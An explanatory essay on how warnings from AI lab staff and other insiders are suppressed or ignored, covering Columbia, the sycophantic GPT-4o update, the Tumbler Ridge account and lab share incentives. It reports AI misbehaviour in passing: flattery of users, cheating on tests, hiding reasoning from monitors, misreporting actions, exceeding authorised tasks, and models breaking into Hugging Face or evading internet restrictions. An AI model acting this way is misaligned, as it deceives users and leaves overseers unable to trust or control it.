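In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can happen. Suppose ten researchers at a lab all think it is moving too fast, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first researcher speaks, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second researcher needs two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. An outsider would then conclude that the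 other nine are content, even though they still think the lab is moving too fast.

A public statement can also change what people know about each other, even if it contains nothing new. Suppose two researchers have told each other in confidence that they are frightened. Each knows the other's opinion, but not whether the other would defend it in front of an executive, and neither knows how many colleagues agree. When someone says the same thing publicly, everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. Each researcher can then see who openly agrees, and can refer to the statement without raising the subject herself.

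In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI applied this reasoning when they signed an open letter urging their employers to reject Pentagon demands that Anthropic had refused. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The letter's stated purpose was to create "shared understanding and solidarity" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

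### Lab staff after Coxon's resignation

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, the public already knew that many lab employees were worried. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that on 28 July, 1,134 people at frontier labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

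But employees could sign that letter without opposing management, so a signature revealed little about whether they would criticise their own employer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi explains that the letter asked the US government to help prepare ways of pacing automated AI development, and did not call for a slowdown at that point. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

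*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but "express fear privately".

Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic quickly backed parts of his account in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Within days, safety researcher Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also made their concerns public.

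*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by Isaac and Conger, quotes messages from a group chat that The New York Times saw. An Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and added, "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and called that a good thing. The members of this chat evidently knew one another's opinions, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain why they had not spoken publicly. They may have been less sure about the opinions of people outside it, such as senior managers and staff at other labs. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

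Staff at several companies then began to organise. The Irish Times describes conversations in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, some of which continued discussions that began after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Two days after Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked people staying in their jobs to think about how to use the leverage this gave them.

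If diffusion of responsibility had been the main obstacle, Coxon's statement should have made others feel less need to speak, because he had already made the point. Instead, more people spoke, as in Granovetter's example. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* offers some support from ordinary workplaces. It found that employees who saw a co-worker speak up tended to feel inspired and to speak up more themselves. But there were other influences too. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Coxon's post, which reached more than 100 million people, must have sent many reporters looking for lab employees to interview.

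### What the staff had noticed

The fears continued into the autumn. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest unreleased models were safe to deploy, according to Daily Sabah's summary of the November Axios article, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The sources also said that rewarding a model during training for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them, and that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

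Together with the September statements, this is strong evidence that lab staff notice the dangers of what they are building. Axios acknowledges that some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite favourable regulation. That view is hard to reconcile with Coxon giving up Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. It also doesn't explain why employees would tell reporters that they fear their executives will put profit before safety.

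The evidence is weaker on how many employees are worried. Two dozen sources are a small part of the workforce at these companies, and people who are alarmed have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt locked in a race, whereas OpenAI's had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Much of the alarm also followed the July break-in, so it does not show that staff would have recognised the danger without a public failure.

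Employees can also fear AI in general and still miss a particular safety failure. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for almost a year, even though some of its senior researchers openly feared human extinction. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His resignation was therefore a warning about where the labs were heading and did not expose a specific lapse. Hussain and colleagues' findings suggest that even worried people could leave such a lapse unreported if each assumes that a colleague has already raised it.

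The companies did not dismiss their employees' fears. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. In response to the November article, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security.

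An employee can warn an executive about a danger, but a single lab may not be able to slow the industry down. The signatories of the July letter acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, and two people told The New York Times that the companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed to pause together. By November, the leaders of both companies had heard the general warning many times and had publicly accepted much of it, so a lack of warning would not explain their decision if they carried on at the same speed.

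## When a warning is given and the organisation does not act

An executive who receives a warning may not notice it among other messages or recognise that it matters. Leaders are insiders too, and whatever misleads an engineer can mislead them. They may own more shares than anyone else, have often approved earlier exceptions to the rules, and know the product mainly through summaries. Leaders who do not act on a warning may have understood the danger and accepted it, or may never have understood it. Either way, staff who see nothing happen may decide that speaking up is useless.

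### The deaf effect

In 2001 Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who studied software projects that had gone badly wrong, described managers who carried on after auditors had told them about the trouble. When decision-makers fail to heed other people's warnings of risk, researchers call it the deaf effect.

Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, tested whether a manager's response to a warning depends on how the manager sees the person giving it. Participants played the manager of a troubled project who received a warning from an internal auditor. They were more likely to heed the warning if they saw the auditor as a partner who wanted the project to succeed than if they saw the auditor as an opponent. The project was imaginary, so the study provides little evidence of how large the effect is in a real company.

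A manager can have a fair reason to discount a warning from someone who objects to everything, since one more objection from that person gives little information. But whether a pump is faulty does not depend on whether the person who reported it is unpleasant, and a manager who focuses on that person's motives may never check the pump's log.

*Can nudging with descriptive norms help internal auditors* builds on the advice that auditors should behave like partners. A manager may listen more to an auditor who grows close to a project, but that auditor may also find less to warn about. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, people acting as auditors came to believe what suited their clients.

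### Who has to prove what

Leaders can also defeat a warning by asking for too much evidence. In safety work, the people who want to go ahead normally have to show that the product is safe. Leaders reverse this burden of proof when they require objectors to show that it is unsafe.

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the pump is defective, and the company wants 95% confidence before it accepts any claim. The launch waits if her manager has to show that the pump is safe, because he can be only 80% confident, but it goes ahead if she has to show that the pump is unsafe, because she is only 20% confident. The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof whenever the chance of a defect is between 5% and 95%, which covers almost every early warning.

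A manager can reverse the burden of proof without saying so, by politely asking a worried engineer whether she can prove that something is wrong. This does most harm when the manager controls the means of proof. If the engineer needs a week of tests to find out whether a pump is faulty, and the manager will not pay for tests until she has shown that it is, she cannot prove her case.

Managers can reasonably object to demands for proof of safety, because no one can prove that a pump will never fail, and a company that insisted on certainty would sell nothing. The sensible standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A company can release a misprinted manual unless someone objects with good reason, but it should not apply that rule to a machine that controls a heart drug.

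### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2011), the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and was moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. The impact breached the heat protection on the wing's front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

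NASA's engineers saw the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch, but no camera had recorded the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such images and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

The first request for images went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, who agreed to look into it. A manager at the contractor that ran the shuttles made a second. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team of engineers assessing the strike, sent a third to his superiors in the engineering department. On 22 January, after NASA managers had begun to approach the Defense Department, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, learned of the request. She asked other managers whether they required the images. None said they did, and she had the request cancelled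 without asking the team studying the strike.

Rocha's request had gone through the engineering department rather than up the shuttle programme's chain of command, so managers took it for something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. He then drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it.

The engineers now had to show that the strike was dangerous, and they needed images to do it. Without them, they had to guess where the foam had landed and use a computer model that had been tested only against pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller. On 24 January they reported that they did not expect the damage to endanger the flight. They also described the uncertainties, but Ham's team heard only a short oral summary with a reassuring conclusion. The managers accepted it, although the analysis was so weak partly because they had refused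 to get images.

The managers therefore understood that foam had hit the wing and that the engineers saw no threat. Foam had struck the shuttle on most earlier flights, in breach of the design requirements, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to regard the damage as something to repair between flights. NASA had come to accept burnt O-rings in the same way before the Challenger accident. The Columbia managers also wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

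Ham had also remarked at a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. That belief made images seem pointless, and nobody had checked it. After the accident, NASA concluded that it might have been able to send the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew if it had learned of the hole within the first week. The rescue would have been difficult and risky, but a photograph would have taken little effort, and even a small chance of finding a fatal hole justified taking one.

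Ham and her colleagues do not seem to have hidden anything. Stephan Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, called the shuttle's staff "good people", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The board still judged that NASA's management practices had caused the accident as much as the foam had.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

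On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for people's mental health.

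Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests of the update looked good and the users liked it, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and some were researching related problems.

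The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The users' approval, which seemed to outweigh the testers' doubts, was weaker evidence than it looked. People tend to like flattery, so a test of whether users liked the model partly measured how much it flattered them. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably pushed the model further towards flattery.

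OpenAI also found that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together, much as three facts that were harmless separately made the pump dangerous. Testers who talk to the finished model experience all the changes together, which is a good reason to listen to them even when each change has passed its own test.

The testers' warning was still hard to act on. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, and points out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. The testers could not say what the fault was, how bad it was or what would fix it. But OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days to investigate without first believing the testers, and the delay would have done the company little harm.

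After the release, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the other measures look good.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an eighteen-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, and then an education assistant and five children at her former school. She then killed herself. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had known since June 2025 about her conversations with ChatGPT.

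OpenAI has confirmed that its automated system flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that the company banned it but did not tell the police. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays the Journal's report, adds that about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some thought the messages pointed to a possible real attack and wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so, and the company's leaders decided not to.

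OpenAI said that it reported users only when it found credible and imminent planning, and that it had found none here. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had since made the criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. After the shooting, the company also discovered that the shooter had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

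Thirty complaints from people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that the company's public relations and policy team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's suit, which relies on what whistleblowers told the Journal, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that neither Lehane nor public relations played any part in the decision. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators had recommended calling the police.

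If the complaints are right, staff responsible for protecting the company's image overruled those responsible for assessing threats. If Kwon is right, the specialists disagreed about a hard case and applied a rule that turned out to be too narrow. Both accounts are consistent with what OpenAI has confirmed.

Hindsight makes the messages look clearer than they were, but some employees wanted to act at the time. It is uncertain whether a call to the police would have saved anyone. The police had already visited the home several times over concerns about the shooter's mental health, and had once temporarily removed guns. They might have treated OpenAI's report as one more concern about someone they already knew, or they might have seen more danger in it than OpenAI could, because they knew about the guns and OpenAI apparently did not.

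The rule in force in June 2025 put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to call the police, because sending armed police to the home of someone who is writing a violent story can do harm, and people tell chatbots things they expect to stay private. But the rule required evidence of imminent planning, which a person planning violence may never type.

If the new rules took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned, and the shooter's account might have come up again. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had brought in outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company would not say exactly when the new rules took effect.

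### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Yet the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex work, so OpenAI gave up an improvement by not releasing it.

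Unlike the evidence against GPT-4o, this warning came as a poor result on a test that OpenAI had chosen beforehand, because the company was already testing for deception and for staying within bounds. Nobody had to argue that a vague unease should outweigh the numbers. Jain's wording also makes release conditional on the model reaching a standard. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment thresholds after its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

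OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* mentions the Hugging Face break-in, a halt to training a few days earlier after another model got round its internet restrictions, a coming Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, and a lawsuit by Florida. Releasing a model known to mislead its users would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. The cancellation therefore cannot show whether OpenAI would have acted on the same results without these pressures.

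OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. By then the company was describing its decision on 6.1 as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Seven weeks is still a meaningful delay in a competitive market, but permanently stopping a model with no replacement would be a harder test of whether the company's leaders listen to warnings.

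Astra also did not test OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o release, to block a launch on a tester's judgement alone, because the measurements supported the worry.

OpenAI has since moved further towards making developers prove that their models are safe. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "safety case" process, announced in November, which calls for stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The effect will depend on who judges the evidence and how often they reject it.

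### Most warnings are false alarms

The warnings in the Columbia, GPT-4o and Tumbler Ridge cases are known because something went wrong afterwards. False alarms, such as odd readings from a faulty sensor, are rarely written about. Yet most warnings in any organisation are false alarms, because serious dangers are rare and puzzling results are common. Leaders who stopped work for every warning would get little done, and their staff would soon stop believing the alarms. Organisations therefore have to filter warnings, and any filter will sometimes discard a real danger.

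Suppose the pump company's staff raise 1,000 concerns a year, and ten of them point to a real danger. A lenient reviewer passes on nine of the ten, along with 30% of the false alarms. A strict reviewer passes on five of the ten and 2% of the false alarms.

| Reviewer | Concerns investigated | Real dangers among them | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Lenient | 306 | 9 | 1 |
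| Strict | 25 | 5 | 5 |

The strict reviewer will probably have the better reputation, because one in five of the concerns she passes on is real, compared with about one in 34 for the lenient reviewer, and she wastes far less of the engineers' time. But she also misses half the dangers, and nobody will notice that she missed them until a patient dies.

How strictly an organisation should filter concerns depends on what it does with the ones that get through. 306 concerns are far too many if each one stops the launch, but if each leads only to an hour spent checking a log, the work is worth doing to prevent a single death. A warning too weak to justify a drastic decision can still justify a quick check. Ham could have taken the engineers seriously by first requesting a photograph, without bringing Columbia home early, and OpenAI could have spent a few more days on GPT-4o without cancelling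 it. The police referral was a harder choice because it was itself a drastic step, but OpenAI could have watched more closely for a new account.

The number of warnings that leaders act on does not measure how well they filter them. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes that it gave no baseline, so the figure could reflect a sensible new threshold or many false alarms. To find out what a filter has missed, someone has to review the warnings it rejected. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked Altman for such a review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026).

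## What AI lab staff stand to lose by speaking

A person who gives a warning may suffer for it even if the organisation acts on the warning. Employees at AI labs can have an unusual amount to lose, because many hold company shares worth several times their salary and may lose a large part of them if they resign or the lab fires them.

### How labs pay their staff

Labs usually pay staff a salary plus company shares, which come in one of two forms. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price set when the company grants the option, so she gains if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give her a share at a later date. Either way, she has to work for a set time before her right to the shares vests, meaning it becomes her own.

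SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes a schedule common among technology companies. Shares vest over four years, but none vest before the end of the first. An employee with a grant of 20,000 shares would own none after eleven months, 5,000 after twelve and all 20,000 after four years. If she left after two years, she would generally keep 10,000 and lose the rest.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Labs therefore organise occasional sales in which investors or the lab itself buy shares from staff. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, or about $11 million each on average, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day*. Staff had to wait two years before they could sell, and about 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million. *OpenAI-Aktie*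 (Walter, 2026) reports a further sale of about $7 billion, in which OpenAI bought the shares with its own money. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026, so its staff still depend on the company to arrange such sales.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. On 30 September, people with Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the other $46 billion depended on people staying. Anthropic has not published each employee's holdings, so outsiders can only estimate them. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 5,100 of the roughly 5,300 employees have more than $1 million each and nearly 600 have more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Sacra, a research firm, counted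 only vested shares and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million.

After a listing, a lock-up usually stops insiders from selling shares for three to six months. Anthropic's is looser than usual at first and stricter later. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results as a listed company, due early next year. After that, most can sell only through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. The seven founders generally have to wait until about May 2027 to sell up to 29% of their shares and until about November 2027 to sell the rest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

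At a steady share price, an employee with $2 million of vested shares could have sold $200,000 worth on the first day and could sell another $700,000 worth after the results, leaving $1.1 million tied up. If she becomes alarmed about a model in the meantime, she cannot quickly sell everything, so she still has a reason to hope she is mistaken. The fixed plans also let executives discuss sensitive matters with staff more openly, because nobody can rush to trade on what they hear.

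### A rule for deciding whether to speak

Shares can affect a warning in two ways. They raise the cost of speaking for an employee who has recognised a danger, and they may also make her less likely to recognise it. For the first effect, the pump engineer's calculation about speaking up can serve again in a simpler form. A person speaks when

p × V > q × L,

where *p* is the chance that speaking makes a difference, *V* is the value she puts on that difference, *q* is the chance that she loses something by speaking, and *L* is the size of the loss.

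Suppose a researcher finds that her lab has misread a safety test. She would pay $1 million to have the mistake corrected, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that speaking up would get it corrected. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab would fire her for speaking up and she would lose her shares.

| Shares at risk | Value of speaking (p × V) | Expected loss (q × L) | What she does |
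|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | Speaks |
| $2 million | $100,000 | $400,000 | Stays silent |

A hypothetical employee with $2 million at risk would speak only if the chance of losing it fell below 5% or the chance that speaking would succeed rose above 40%. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests repaying whistleblowers half of what they lose. That would cut her expected loss to $200,000, still too much for her to speak.

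The financial pressure on an employee to stay quiet depends on how much she could lose, which may be far less than she owns. A lab that fires her normally keeps only her unvested shares, so $2 million in shares might keep her quiet the day before they vest but should not the day after. She could wait a day to speak, but if some of her shares vest every month, she will always have a reason to wait for the next batch.

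The rule also treats a dollar as worth the same to everybody. Economists often assume instead that people care about the proportion of their wealth they gain or lose. On a standard logarithmic scale, losing 85% of one's wealth is about 18 times as bad as losing 10%. A researcher who already has $18 million can therefore risk another $2 million more easily than someone for whom $2 million is nearly everything. Share sales and stock market listings may free some employees to speak, even though they make the sums at stake larger.

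Fear of losing money explains silence about modest problems better than silence about catastrophic ones. If the researcher valued preventing a disaster at $1 billion, a 0.05% chance of preventing it by speaking would outweigh an expected loss of $400,000. Someone who believes her lab may kill millions of people and still says nothing probably thinks speaking is almost useless, or has a reason other than money.

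### Whether shares change what staff believe

In experiments that randomly gave people a stake in a dispute, participants came to judge the evidence in favour of their own side, even when they were paid to be accurate. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on AI lab staff, so the evidence about them is indirect.

Owning shares clearly does not stop staff from fearing AI in general, as Hubinger and others showed in September. But a colleague's gloomy view of the next ten years does not force anyone to delay a launch. A financial stake probably has more influence on narrow, ambiguous questions where one answer would be expensive, such as whether one odd test result justifies delaying next week's model.

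METR, which does not pay its staff in Anthropic shares, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and attributed much less of the low risk to the company's safeguards than Anthropic had. This is what one would expect if owning shares made Anthropic's staff too confident. But people also tend to think well of their own work when they own no shares, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of money.

A better test would show the same anonymous results to employees with large and small holdings and compare how worried they were. But the two groups may differ in other ways. People who joined Anthropic in its first two years have more shares, and they may also have joined with different views about risk. Still, the size of a holding depends partly on luck. Anthropic's outstanding options from 2023 and earlier had an average exercise price of 52 cents, compared with $1.30 for those granted in 2024, so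 a grant of the same initial value may have contained about twice as many options for someone who arrived slightly earlier. Comparing people hired a few months apart for similar jobs would be a reasonable start.

An employee who plans to give her money away still has a stake in the company's share price. Anthropic lets people hired before 17 May 2024 pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and adds three shares for each one they pledge. If such an employee has $2 million in vested shares and pledges $1 million, her charities stand to receive $4 million. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost her $100,000 and the charities $400,000. Someone who cares little about being rich could find the charities' loss harder to accept than her own. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their gains, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

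### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had used shares to discourage former employees from criticising it. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the agreement would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

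Departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement could lose their vested shares or the ability to sell them. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, those who signed took on unlimited liability for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation, and most staff probably did sign. Gizmodo reports that some had only a week to decide.

A former employee is normally freer to speak than current staff, because she has no job or unvested shares to lose. But OpenAI's exit terms put her vested shares at risk. If she stayed silent, outsiders could not tell whether she was content or had signed away the right to complain, and the terms barred her from telling them.

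Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned in 2024. AIWI puts the vested shares he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. If he thought there was an even chance of losing them, he accepted an expected loss of $1 million to remain free to criticise the company. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so he was not free to disclose its secrets.

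Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He wrote that he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published leaked documents with such terms, signed by him and other executives. He therefore had the chance to read the terms, though he may have signed without doing so.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said, as quoted by NBC Los Angeles. The company promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former staff from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, according to Quartz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports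 that the company released a majority of them. AIWI, citing a post on LessWrong, says the terms had bound more than 500 people, of whom five have publicly confirmed their release. The others may also have been released but seen no reason to announce it.

Kokotajlo kept his shares, as *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* records. If Altman was right that nobody had ever lost any, the threat had worked without OpenAI carrying it out. Bullock and Arnold similarly argue that a court might well refuse to enforce a broad confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but that few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

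### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements hinder them. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

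The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints, asked the companies to accept four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- They would give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
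- They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter's signatories for offering few details. The criticism is fair, because readers could not tell whether the signatories knew of something terrible or of nothing in particular. But the signatories were objecting to confidentiality agreements, and someone bound by one would have had to write much the same letter in either case. The episode later influenced legislators in California and Washington.

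### Coxon's forfeited shares

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He told Axios that employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the listing. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably kept their shares. Coxon could have published the same statement two months later. His choice not to wait is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

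He also still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too, which risked lowering the value of those shares and counts against the suspicion that he spoke out to damage a competitor. Holding them may still have made it easier to give up his Anthropic shares. Outsiders cannot say how much he sacrificed without knowing what each holding was worth.

Coxon feared that a lab under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process". His concern was about the future, so he could voice it without revealing confidential evidence. It is harder for an employee to expose a particular failed test, because the proof usually belongs to the company.

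### Leak investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak on 1 October 2026 after a leak investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, traces the investigation to a September article about OpenAI's model Astra. The article described a design that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing Signal messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their Signal chats.

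The three deny breaking any rules. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI let outside researchers work in its offices for six days. The three also wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

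In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It told CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*) that there had been a pattern of misconduct. The company has reason to worry about its secrets, since a man was under arrest on suspicion of bugging its meeting rooms a few weeks before the dismissals became public.

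Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety concerns here because the same design can be both. Competitors would like to know how Astra's design works, and safety researchers outside the company would like to know that it makes the model harder to monitor. A clear policy could let staff discuss the monitoring problem without disclosing how the design works, but if the policy is vague, a cautious employee will discuss neither.

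In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

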